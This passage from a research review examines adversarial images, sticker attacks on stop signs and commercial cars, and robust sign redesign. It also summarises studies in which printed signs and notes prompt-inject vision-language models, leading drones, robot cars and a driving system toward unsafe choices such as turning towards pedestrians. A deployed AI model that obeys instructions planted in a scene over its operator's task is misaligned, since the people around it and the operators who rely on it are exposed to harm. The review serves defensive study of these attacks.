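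The choice of alternative labels also greatly affected how often people agreed with the network. One pattern contained a glowing orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano". With random alternatives, volcano is an easy guess. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all involve a similar shape and colour. Across ten patterns, agreement fell from 49.8 per cent with random alternatives to 28.5 per cent with similar ones, barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance. The network had picked its label out of 1,000 with more than 99 per cent confidence. People evidently notice some of the same colours and curves as the network but need much more to identify an object.

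Zhou and Firestone suggest that human intuition could help defend against such images. A person who notices odd marks on a speed limit sign, for instance, has only a few other numbers to consider that a car might read instead. But in the experiment closest to this case, people who had to guess which wrong digit a network had read in an altered image of a digit were right only 16 per cent of the time on average, against 11 per cent by chance. An inspector could still remove the marks without knowing what number a car would read. But Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could decipher tiny changes spread over every pixel, and an inspector might not notice those at all.

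### When the same alterations affect people

People are slightly susceptible to adversarial examples too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered pictures so that ten networks would confuse, for example, cats with dogs. To bring the networks closer to human vision, they added a first stage that blurs each picture towards its edges, as the eye does away from the centre of its gaze. They then showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of visual noise, and asked which of two animals or two vegetables they had seen.

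Any visible pattern might make a picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers added the same pattern upside down, which disturbs the picture about as much but no longer lines up with the animal. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, among 38 people, the pattern raised the error rate by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points more when it was upright than when it was upside down.

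The effect also appeared when people could look for as long as they liked. In three further experiments with about 390 people each, Veerabadran and colleagues showed two nearly identical versions of one photograph and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. In two of these experiments, the photograph didn't show a cat. The changes to the photograph ranged from 2 to 16 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. People chose the version that the networks rated as more cat-like roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and larger changes had a stronger effect.

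People and networks respond to some of the same faint patterns, but networks respond much more strongly. An alteration that reverses a network's answer only slightly influences a person who has to choose between two versions of the same picture, so there is little reason to fear that a sticker designed to fool cars will also fool drivers.

### What a system can do and what a test shows

Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that a system can have an ability and still give a wrong answer when tested on it. The argument uses the distinction between competence and performance from the study of language. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) defines competence as a system's internal knowledge and performance as its observable behaviour. For example, someone who knows the answer to a question may still get it wrong because they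 misheard the question.

The human eye is one such limit. Some adversarial changes are smaller than a single brightness step on a screen, so nobody can see them. People's resistance to these changes doesn't prove that their brains recognise objects in a better way.

A network's answers also depend on the labels it is allowed to give. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is a dog. A network that must output one of 1,000 labels can't express this difference, so "bagel" may be the closest label it has for a round golden blob. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) also warn, in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, that researchers' human way of seeing can distort how they interpret a machine's results.

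The distinction helps predict whether a gap will close. If a network already responds to shape but gives more weight to texture, different training may be enough, as it was for ResNet-50. No training will help if the camera can't resolve the sign. But the safety of someone crossing the road depends only on performance, because a car that misses a stop sign is just as dangerous whether its network lacks the concept or failed to use it that time.

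### Illusions in people and machines

Illusions test likeness more directly, because an observer with human vision should make specific mistakes. They fall into three groups:

- Some affect people but not simple software. Two equal lines look different in length when one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other has them pointing outwards. A program that counts pixels gets the right answer.
- Others affect machines but not people. The elephant-skinned cat is an example, and so are the patterns like television static that networks labelled as animals.
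- A few affect both. The wallpaper illusion occurs in people and in stereo matching software, and a clean mirror can mislead people, cameras and lidar.

The groups depend on the kind of machine. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text or actions, are trained on many descriptions of famous illusions. If one answers that the two lines are equal, it may have compared them, or it may have recognised the picture and repeated the standard explanation.

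Ullman (2024) separated these possibilities in *The Illusion-Illusion* by testing models on pictures that resemble a famous illusion but contain no trick, such as a pair of lines in which one really is longer. Models of that period often labeled these pictures as illusions anyway. Vo and colleagues (2025) found a similar error in counting. They showed models familiar things with one detail changed, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three, and the models tended to give the usual number.

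That habit could be dangerous on a road, where the unusual detail is often what matters. A model that has learned that a junction has a green arrow, or that a certain kind of lorry has its trailer attached, must still detect when this isn't so. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) applies a stricter test to 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. To pass, a model must flip its answer when the picture changes in a way that reverses the truth, which a model that relies on memory should fail to do. It must also keep its answer when only irrelevant details or the wording of the question change, and a model that guesses should fail here.

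Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Believing?*, tested newer models on a mixture of illusions and pictures with something odd in them. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 43.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, without the pictures | 39.6 |
| GPT-5 chat | 35.2 |
| Random choice | 29.1 |

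GPT-4 Turbo beat random choice without receiving any pictures, and in one of the six categories it scored 88. Some of the questions can therefore be guessed from general knowledge of how illusions usually work. On the odd pictures, by contrast, GPT-5 chat scored no more than about 2, while random choice scored 28, which suggests that the model consistently chose the answer that would normally be true. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 44 on the same pictures.

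Progress has been fast but uneven. Google's score rose by 14 points from one version of its model to the next, while GPT-5 chat did worse than the older GPT-4o. Companies have since released stronger models than any of these, so the table is a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. The benchmark is also made up of puzzle pictures, so its scores are little direct evidence of how well a car's vision system finds pedestrians.

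### Whether human-like vision would be enough

If developers built a machine that saw exactly as people do, roads and buildings would suit it as well as they suit people, but it would also make the same mistakes, and people make many on roads. Hu and colleagues found that human accuracy drops beyond a certain level of frost, and the machine's accuracy would start to drop at the same level. The machine would share people's expectations too, so it could miss a pedestrian away from the crossing, as experienced drivers often do.

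Fog shows how little human-like vision would help in some conditions. The contrast between an object and its background falls with distance d roughly as

C = C₀ · e^(−βd)

where C₀ is the contrast close up and β depends on how thick the fog is. Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains. Take a visibility of 50 metres and a car travelling at 80 km/h, with one second to react and firm braking of 7 metres per second squared. The car needs about 57 metres to stop. A driver who needs 5 per cent contrast to notice a dark object would see it at 50 metres, which is too late, and so would a machine with the same eyesight.

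A camera system that could work with half as much contrast would detect the object at about 62 metres, just in time. Slowing to 60 km/h would help more, because it cuts the stopping distance to about 37 metres. Neither remedy makes the machine's vision more human. The first requires it to see better than people, and adding radar would also make the car less like a person. The second requires only that the car recognise fog and slow down.

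When an attentive person supervises a machine, it can help if the two make different mistakes, because a supervisor who made exactly the same mistakes would catch none of the machine's. Similarly, two sensors with unrelated errors together miss fewer obstacles than either alone.

If machine and human vision were more alike, it would change who benefits from adapting the surroundings. When machines and drivers fail in the same places, street lighting or a clearer sign helps both, and a city can justify the expense by the benefit to drivers alone. If a machine fails where people have no trouble, as with a railing, changing the street helps only the machine, and its developer has a stronger obligation to fix the software.

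Even if new models had no such weaknesses, older ones would remain in use. Cars often stay on the road for more than ten years, and a software update can't always make up for an old camera or a slow processor. A city deciding whether to replace its signs therefore has to consider the weakest systems still on the road as well as the best ones in the laboratory.

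## How far deliberate tampering threatens systems in use

Researchers have known since 2017 that a few stickers can make a neural network misread a stop sign, but they still disagree about whether this endangers anyone on a real road. Much depends on whether an attack designed on one model also works on a car whose software is secret, which the early experiments didn't test.

### Stickers on a stop sign

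In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, which caused a classifier to label it a 45 mph speed limit sign. They used the attacker's search described earlier, averaging the loss over pictures of the sign in varied conditions. They also penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce and confined the changes to areas shaped like graffiti, which people expect to see on signs and usually ignore.

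In the laboratory test, the stickers caused the intended error in every image taken from fixed positions. When the researchers drove a car towards the sign, the stickers caused the same error in 84.8 per cent of the video frames they checked.

Eykholt and colleagues had an easier task than attacking a car on sale. They had built the classifier themselves, so they knew its weights. It also received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car's detector has to find the sign in a whole street scene. A reply titled *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised the objection about detectors, but Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to a YOLO detector. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) still cited several studies in which stickered signs posed no danger to detectors, though it noted that other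 attacks on detectors worked.

### Tests on cars that people can buy

Wang and colleagues took the dispute beyond laboratory models by testing four commercial cars, borrowed or rented, all from model years 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they don't say which four, but they list five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs and one both, which gave the researchers five functions to attack.

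The researchers tested hiding attacks, in which stickers make a detector miss a sign. They chose three published methods whose stickers had already fooled models other than the ones they were designed on in physical tests: a version of Eykholt and colleagues' RP₂ adapted for detectors, and two later methods, SIB and FTE. Nobody had released the code, so the researchers rebuilt each method after consulting its inventors. They used each method to design stickers on two public detectors, a YOLO model and a version of Faster R-CNN.

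The researchers tested all 30 combinations of three methods, two detectors and five functions, running each three times. They did this on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons, driving at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed every time. The other two succeeded every time, both against the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both kinds of sign, but neither success carried over to that car's speed-limit function. The overall success rate was therefore 6.7 per cent, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer between models.

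Laboratory results were also a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the best published transfer rate, 89.8 per cent, and its inventors had reported success against a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here. RP₂ had a published rate of only 18.9 per cent but produced one of the two successes. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer. They suspect it may come from an effort to reduce false alarms or from an older model design, but couldn't check without access to the software.

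Three runs are too few to judge any single combination reliably. An attack that works 40 per cent of the time could succeed in all three, and one that works half the time could fail in all three. The combined result is firmer, because all 84 runs of the other 28 combinations failed. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous, because it counts every car that five brands sold, while they tested only one model from each of four brands.

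The tests also measured only what appeared on the dashboard, not whether a car would drive through a junction. A driver can still see a stop sign that the car fails to display. A driverless car may have the sign on a stored map, but a map couldn't have helped in these tests because no map includes temporary signs on a car park roof.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues think spatial memorisation may be a major reason why so many attacks failed. To test for it, they parked each of four cars facing a sign, showed the sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still treated the sign as present after 60 seconds in every run.

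This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to create a false one. Suppose a car takes ten frames as it approaches a sign, and the result in each frame is independent of the others. An attack that hides a stop sign in 90 per cent of frames hides it in all ten only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The rest of the time, the car detects the sign at least once and remembers it. An attack that makes a false sign appear in only 10 per cent of frames is more dangerous, because it succeeds at least once in ten frames 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

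Real frames aren't independent. Neighbouring frames show almost the same view, so stickers that work in one usually work in the next. If all ten frames always gave the same result, the two attacks would succeed 90 and 10 per cent of the time, and the memory would make no difference. Real approaches fall between that case and full independence.

Wang and colleagues' own measure uses stretches of road instead of single frames. They divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign:

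m = d / (v × t)

Here d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to memorise a detection. If the attack works in a share fⱼ of the frames in stretch j, then

hiding succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

a false sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If an attack works in half the frames of each of five stretches, it succeeds in hiding a sign 3 per cent of the time, because it must work in all five stretches. It succeeds in creating a false sign 97 per cent of the time, because it needs to work in only one. Earlier studies averaged over all frames, which would give 50 per cent for both.

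The researchers printed the three hiding attacks, tested them outdoors on public detectors and calculated success both ways. The system-level figures assume spatial memorisation and speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

| Hiding attack | Frames, original detector | System level, original detector | Frames, other detectors | System level, other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
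| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail because it works poorly over a single range of distances. On its original detector, RP₂ hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The version of SIB that makes a stop sign appear where there is none had a calculated success rate of 87.6 per cent on the original detector and 64.2 per cent on others, the latter about five times the rate for hiding.

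Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed on real cars, though, because the one car without spatial memorisation resisted all six attacks against it, and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. The slow driving may also have made the cars look safer than they are. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. The extra time gives it more chances to detect and store the sign, so the same stickers might work better at normal speeds.

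A bigger gap is that Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on the cars. They left out false signs, which their own calculations suggest are the greater danger, and attacks that turn one sign into another, as in the original experiment. They found only two earlier studies that had tested a commercial vehicle, each with a single model. The low success rate is therefore good evidence that stickers rarely hide signs from current cars, but little evidence about false signs. Carmakers also face a trade-off, because requiring a car to detect a sign for longer before storing it makes false signs harder to create but real ones easier to hide.

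### Printed words as commands

Vision-language models have an additional weakness, because they can treat words in a scene as instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for signs whose wording and appearance would make a model give a chosen answer from many viewpoints. Their attacker doesn't know the model's weights, but knows the task and the developer's written instructions to the model, and can test signs on the model beforehand.

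The paper reports simulated attacks on three systems. The first was a drone that had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing. The second was CloudTrack, which finds and follows objects from the air. A false police marking made it identify a civilian car as a police car. The third was DriveLM, a research system that decides how to drive by answering a series of questions about the road. The introduction gives success rates of up to 95.5 per cent for aerial tracking, 81.8 per cent for DriveLM and 68.1 per cent for drone landing, but the results section of the revised version gives about 92 per cent for tracking and 72.8 per cent for landing.

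Those rates are for images the researchers had used to design the signs. They then tried the same signs on new images with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
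| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

On the driving task, InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time with no sign present, and the sign raised that by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer errors without the sign but was much easier to mislead with it. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new images to its better ability to read. Improving a machine's vision can therefore make this kind of attack more effective.

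The landing and tracking images came from simulators. For DriveLM, the researchers added signs digitally to real street recordings. They also ran a flight simulation in which the model's answers controlled the drone. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it chose the debris-covered roof in 92 per cent of runs when a sign there said it was safe to land.

The only physical vehicle Burbano and colleagues tested was a small robot car in a hallway. They blocked its way with a second robot and put a printed sign on that robot or beside it. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 87.8 per cent of cases with the sign on the second robot and 92.5 per cent with the sign beside it, compared with 4.3 per cent with no sign. In one case, its written explanation mentioned a possible collision but still treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to move. The researchers didn't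 test a production car, so their results don't show that any car on sale is vulnerable.

The car industry responded that the experiment left out most of what a real car uses. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, said that such an attack would matter only if a car relied entirely on one of these models (Ismail, 2026, in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*). Its own system combines several models with fixed safety rules. In the company's example, the camera, radar and lidar each produce a decision on whether to brake, and the car follows the majority. An unnamed source at a self-driving company told Ismail that no production car had yet been controlled solely by a vision-language model.

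Mobileye has a commercial interest in this answer, but its reasoning is sound for obstacles, since a printed sign doesn't change the distance radar measures to an object ahead. The reasoning is weaker for directions, because radar and lidar have no obstacle to detect if a sign sends a car the wrong way into an empty one-way street. Mobileye says its shared map helps here, because the car gives less weight to a new sign that other vehicles have ignored. But a genuine diversion sign is also new at first, and the first cars to reach it have no record of how other vehicles responded.

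### The cost of ignoring written instructions

An attacker may not need to optimise the sign. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, put ordinary printed notes in a robot arm's workspace. They photographed the scene and asked three models to plan how to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. Some of the 20 notes looked like labels, while others were worded as if they came from an operator or contradicted the task. The attacks succeeded in 27.0 per cent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. No robot carried out the plans, and developers have since released stronger models.

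More detailed orders from the operator didn't protect the models. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time when the command spelled out the full sorting rule, compared with 21.3 per cent for a simple order to put a fruit in the blue basket. In 99.9 per cent of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Sharper cameras wouldn't help, because the models had evidently read the notes correctly and followed them when they shouldn't have.

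Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simple defences:

- An extra instruction to disregard text in the scene was 75 to 100 per cent effective, depending on the model.
- A separate step to verify the plan was 85 to 100 per cent effective.
- Software that masked all text before the model received the image was 100 per cent effective.

The tests of these defences used the same 20 notes, so the results don't show whether the defences would still work if an attacker rewrote a note to get round them. Masking would probably work best against rewritten notes, because the model never receives the text. But masking also stops a robot from reading labels and a car from reading diversion signs.

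Burbano and colleagues make the same objection to masking and give the example of roadworkers who direct traffic with handheld signs. They also consider having machines obey only authenticated instructions. This could work in a home, where the robot can recognize the residents, but not on a public street, where any stranger may have a good reason to hold up a sign. They conclude that a machine has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in the situation. For a car, this could mean that a sign may change its route but never override the rule against driving into people.

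Other recent work suggests the weakness is widespread. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that signs chosen without any access to the target system had high success rates in both simulated and real settings. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which examines smart glasses, notes that researchers have studied such attacks mainly on digital images and have done little work on physical attacks. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection can probably never be ruled out completely, because language models can't reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from malicious ones.

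### Why a vandal would bother

A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign has easier methods than adversarial stickers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone can knock the sign over, put a bag on it or cover it with a picture of another sign. Knocking the sign over works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

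Signs blow down in the wind, and some people wear T-shirts with speed limits printed on them, so carmakers have to cope with missing and false signs even if nobody tampers with one. Gilmer and colleagues add that a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary images, as adversarial training can, might cause cars to misread more signs overall.

One reply is that stickers can stay up for longer than a sign stays missing. Drivers notice and report a missing stop sign, but they can still read a sign with some graffiti on it. Suppose a city replaces a missing sign within two days and leaves graffiti for 60. Even if the stickers work on only one car in 15, they will affect twice as many cars as the missing sign. This reply matters most for an attacker who wants to harm machines in particular, perhaps to discredit one company's cars, because someone who only wants to cause a crash has no reason to spare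 human drivers.

Scale is a less convincing reason to treat misleading stickers as worse than ordinary vandalism. Cars of the same model usually run similar software, so stickers that make one car misread a sign will probably affect the others, and anyone can print more copies. But the attacker still has to visit every sign, as an ordinary vandal would, and Wang and colleagues found that most designs failed on the cars they tested. A sign on the back of a lorry could reach many more vehicles, but once the manufacturer learned of the attack, it could protect every car with one software update.

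Attackers may also find it easier to deny what they did. Stickers that resemble graffiti look like petty vandalism, and a person holding a sign can walk away with it. Burbano and colleagues found that signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders might not understand the sign. The car's camera images would make denial harder, provided that the car stores them and somebody examines them.

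The objection that a vandal could just remove the sign is weaker against printed commands and false signs, because removing a sign can't make a drone choose a particular roof or a car turn left. People can already misdirect human drivers with a fake diversion sign, but a driver who sees pedestrians on the crossing will normally stop anyway. In the DriveLM example, the system identified the pedestrians and still chose to turn towards them.

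Researchers staged all the attacks in these studies, so the results don't show whether anyone has maliciously attacked a vision system on a public road. Such an attack could go unrecognized, because a police officer who found stickers on a stop sign after a crash would probably take them for graffiti. If the car had stored its images, investigators could test for an attack by digitally removing the stickers, running both versions through the car's software and checking whether the output changes.

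## Whether redesigned objects and signs are recognised more reliably

A designer can raise a network's confidence in recognising a stop sign with the same search that an attacker uses to find stickers that lower it. Salman and colleagues optimised the surfaces of objects so that a model recognises them more reliably, and called the results unadversarial objects. They had in mind objects that the system's designer controls, such as the parts a factory robot handles. Other researchers have since redesigned road signs in a similar way, but a road sign also has to withstand attackers and remain readable to drivers.

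### The attack in reverse

Salman and colleagues take the attacker's formula and look for the allowed change that makes the loss as small as possible instead of as large:

δ_unadv = arg min L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ in Δ

Someone who could set every pixel of the image would hardly need this formula, because they could write the correct label straight into the picture. In practice a designer controls only the object. The camera, the weather and the background decide the rest. A printed patch therefore has to lower the loss on average, over many photographs and positions:

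θ* = arg min over θ of E[ L(f(T(x, θ)), y) ]

Here θ is the set of colours in the patch, and T(x, θ) is the photograph x with the patch pasted in at a random place, size and angle. The search for a tiger patch runs as follows:

1. Start with a patch of random colours.
2. Paste it into a batch of tiger photographs.
3. Compute how the loss responds to each colour value in the patch.
4. Move every value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
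5. Repeat until the loss stops falling.

The method doesn't change the network, so it works with an already trained model, provided the designer has the model's weights or a close substitute.

Salman and colleagues report that a patch covering 5 per cent of the picture raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 26.3 per cent. In their main text, they say the network was ResNet-50, which normally gets about 76 per cent of these photographs right, so a gain of 26.3 percentage points would take it past 100 per cent. The figure may be a proportional gain, or it may be a percentage-point gain for the smaller ResNet-18, which they name in their appendix and which starts at about 70 per cent. Either way, accuracy with the patch would be roughly 96 per cent.

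On photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise and blur, a patch of the same size added an average of 31.7 percentage points. The researchers pasted in the patch before damaging each picture, so the damage affected the patch too, and they had used none of this damage when designing it. This is good evidence that a patch can help in conditions its designer didn't foresee.

QR codes did much worse in the same test. ImageNet networks usually take pictures 224 pixels wide, so a patch covering 5 per cent of the picture is about 50 pixels across. The smallest standard QR code has 21 squares on each side, so each square is little more than two pixels wide, and blur easily merges neighbouring squares. A network can still use whatever colours and shapes survive in an optimised patch. But a QR code, like a bar code, has built-in error checks, so a badly damaged one usually gives no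 reading instead of a wrong one.

The researchers also assigned each category a fixed pattern of random noise and trained a network to use the patterns. This network did worse on damaged pictures than an unmodified network did with optimised patches. So the choice of pattern matters, and a distinctive mark for each category isn't enough.

### A label that anyone can move

Much of the gain may come from the network recognising the patch instead of the object. The search adjusts the tiger patch until the network labels the image "tiger", and it pastes the patch at random, so the patch often lands beside the animal. An attacker who wanted a network to label a dog "tiger" would run almost the same search on photographs of other things. Salman and colleagues don't report what happens when a patch is on the wrong object, but the network would probably misclassify that object.

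On a street, a vandal could peel off a sticker that helps machines recognise a speed limit sign and put it on a stop sign. Building the pattern into the whole surface of the sign would make this harder. The risk hardly matters on a landing pad, where the owner wants a label and few people can reach it.

### Surfaces, a landing pad and four household objects

Salman and colleagues also optimised whole surfaces. Graphics software draws a three-dimensional object from a random position in front of a random photograph, and the network classifies the picture. The search finds which colours to change by tracking which point on the surface each pixel shows, an approximation that ignores lighting.

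The researchers designed surfaces for a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a lorry with a trailer, then placed the objects in a simulated city. They took pictures from 1,000 camera positions at each of five locations, in clear and bad weather. The network recognised all four objects more often with the new surfaces. Because the standard warplane was hard to see in the simulator, they also tried a plain white one. The network did even worse with it, so the new surfaces evidently didn't help by making the objects easier for people to see.

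For the landing pad, the network had to estimate a position instead of naming an object. The researchers trained it on simulated pictures taken from above and then, with the network fixed, searched for the pad surface that minimised

E[ (x̂ − x)² + (ŷ − y)² ]

where x and y are the pad's true position relative to the drone and x̂ and ŷ are the network's estimates. The drone used these estimates to steer itself over the pad. With the optimised surface it landed correctly more often and took less time, including in simulated bad weather. The camera always pointed straight down, however, so this experiment didn't test an approach from an odd angle, one of the difficulties that had motivated the work.

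For a physical test, the researchers printed patches on an ordinary inkjet printer, taped them to four objects and photographed each object in 18 poses, with and without its patch.

| Object | Correct without patch | Correct with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 22% | 83% |
| Eggnog container | 22% | 44% |
| Coffee pot | 39% | 56% |
| Toy warplane | 67% | 83% |

These percentages correspond to 27 correct answers out of 72 without the patches and 48 with them. The patches still helped when printed and seen in real light, but the toy car accounts for 11 of the 21 extra correct answers. The coffee pot and the warplane were each recognised in only three more photographs.

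### Choosing the signs and the model together

Road signs need a different objective, because someone may tamper with them after the designer has finished. Shua and colleagues extend the min-max formula for adversarial training by letting the developer choose the sign as well as the model:

min over s and f of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f(xₛ + δ), y) ]

Here s is the sign standard and xₛ is a picture of a sign drawn to that standard. In the experiments, the outlines and red borders stayed the same, and only the pictograms (the symbols inside the borders) could change.

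They used seven German signs, three prohibitions and four warnings, including "no overtaking", "slippery road" and "children". They inserted the pictograms into real scenes and applied random combinations of effects such as blur, noise and darkness, which gave 22,050 pictures. The design search had two parts:

- For the shapes, they collected five alternative drawings of each pictogram from the internet. They trained five models on each alternative and kept the drawing that gave the best average robust accuracy on a separate set of pictures.
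- For the colours, they trained the model briefly, attacked it, and moved each pictogram's colour a small step in the direction that lowered the loss under attack. They repeated this hundreds of times, so the model and the colours developed together.

They ran the search separately for faint changes of up to 8 steps in 255 across the whole picture and for four square stickers covering about 5 per cent of it. All the models in the table had adversarial training, so the gains are in addition to that defence.

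| Attack and network | Robust accuracy, old signs | Robust accuracy, new signs | Unattacked accuracy, old signs | Unattacked accuracy, new signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint changes, ResNet | 49.3% | 74.4% | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| Faint changes, MobileNet | 28.1% | 60.6% | 77.3% | 89.3% |
| Faint changes, VGG | 48.6% | 73.9% | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| Stickers, ResNet | 67.5% | 83.9% | 95.8% | 97.1% |
| Stickers, MobileNet | 45.3% | 69.9% | 92.5% | 95.6% |

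Shua and colleagues emphasise a gain of 25.18 points, which ResNet achieved against faint changes. MobileNet gained more than 32 points but started much lower. The new designs also raised accuracy on unattacked signs, which adversarial training usually lowers. The attacks still succeeded often, and the researchers applied them only digitally.

Most of the improvement came from colour, which may be hard to extend to a full set of signs. The search pushed the colours towards the corners of colour space, where red, green and blue are each fully on or fully off. Giving each sign a different corner at random worked less well than the search, so the separation between colours doesn't fully explain the result. There are eight corners, or seven without white, which was enough for the experiment's seven signs. Germany has at least 43 kinds of sign, so many colours would have to be closer together,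 even if a prohibition and a warning could share a colour because their outlines differ. Shua and colleagues say the method isn't ready for real roads, and they suggest number plates as an application with fewer economic and political constraints.

### Making every piece identify the sign

Another way to protect a sign is to spread the features that identify it so widely that no sticker can cover enough of them. *RED* (Robust Environmental Design; Yang, 2024) keeps each sign's shape and lettering but fills the background with a grid of coloured squares that is different for each kind of sign. Software classifies one small piece of the picture at a time, with the rest masked, and takes a majority vote.

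Suppose the software cuts a square sign into nine equal pieces and classifies every undamaged piece correctly. A sticker that turns three of them into votes for the same wrong sign loses by six votes to three. One that turns four still loses, by five to four, but one that turns five can win. With m pieces, k of them corrupted, the correct answer is safe as long as

m − k > k

A square sticker covering 10 per cent of this sign is slightly narrower than one of its nine pieces. Wherever it is placed, it can touch at most four pieces, so the other five still form a majority in the vote. A square sticker covering 30 per cent can overlap all nine pieces if placed in the middle, so the result is no longer guaranteed, although about 90 per cent of each corner piece would remain visible. Several small stickers could also remove the guarantee by touching five pieces, even if they covered very little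 of the sign.

The vote also fails if the undamaged pieces are hard to identify. On LISA, a set of American sign pictures, a piece covering 13 per cent of the picture was enough to identify an ordinary sign only half the time. At that rate, in the nine-piece example with three pieces corrupted, about three of the other six would vote correctly, which is no more than the attacker's three votes. With a three-by-three coloured grid, pieces of the same size were enough 96 per cent of the time.

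Yang finds the grids by minimising the total loss over all pictures i and all masks j:

min over α and f of Σᵢ Σⱼ L(f(gⱼ(xᵢ, α)), yᵢ)

where α is the set of background colours and gⱼ is the mask that leaves piece j visible. Unlike the method of Shua and colleagues, this has no inner search for an attack, so the designer doesn't have to predict which kind of patch someone will use. It is still a defence against patches only, since a faint change to the whole picture would reach every piece.

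The next table gives Yang's results for LISA and for GTSRB, a set of German signs.

| Signs and method | No attack | Black and white stickers | Patch over 10% | Patch over 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, ordinary signs, no vote | 99% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| LISA, ordinary signs, vote | 82% | 88% | 75% | 63% |
| LISA, RED signs, vote | 99% | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| GTSRB, ordinary signs, no vote | 99% | 20% | 15% | 2% |
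| GTSRB, ordinary signs, vote | 84% or 96% | 75% | 91% | 87% |
| GTSRB, RED signs, vote | 99% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

Voting accounts for most of the protection against patches. With a 10 per cent patch on LISA signs, voting raised accuracy from 5 to 75 per cent, and the coloured backgrounds raised it further to 99 per cent. Voting alone lowered accuracy on unattacked LISA signs by 17 points, but adding the backgrounds removed this loss.

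Some of the numbers need checking. Yang gives both 84 and 96 per cent for voting on unattacked German signs. On ordinary LISA signs, voting apparently worked better with stickers than without, which a real attack shouldn't cause, though different sets of test pictures might explain it. The errors seem to be in the comparison, not in the results for the new signs, but they make the size of the improvement uncertain.

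Yang's own data are also evidence against very fine grids. With the smallest pieces, accuracy on LISA fell from 96 per cent for a three-by-three grid to 90 per cent for ten by ten. On the German signs (GTSRB) it was only 61 per cent with the best grid, though pieces covering 20 per cent of the picture raised this to 98 or 99 per cent with the two coarser grids. One likely reason for the lower accuracy on small German pieces is that GTSRB has 43 kinds of sign and LISA has 16, so there are more possibilities to rule out.

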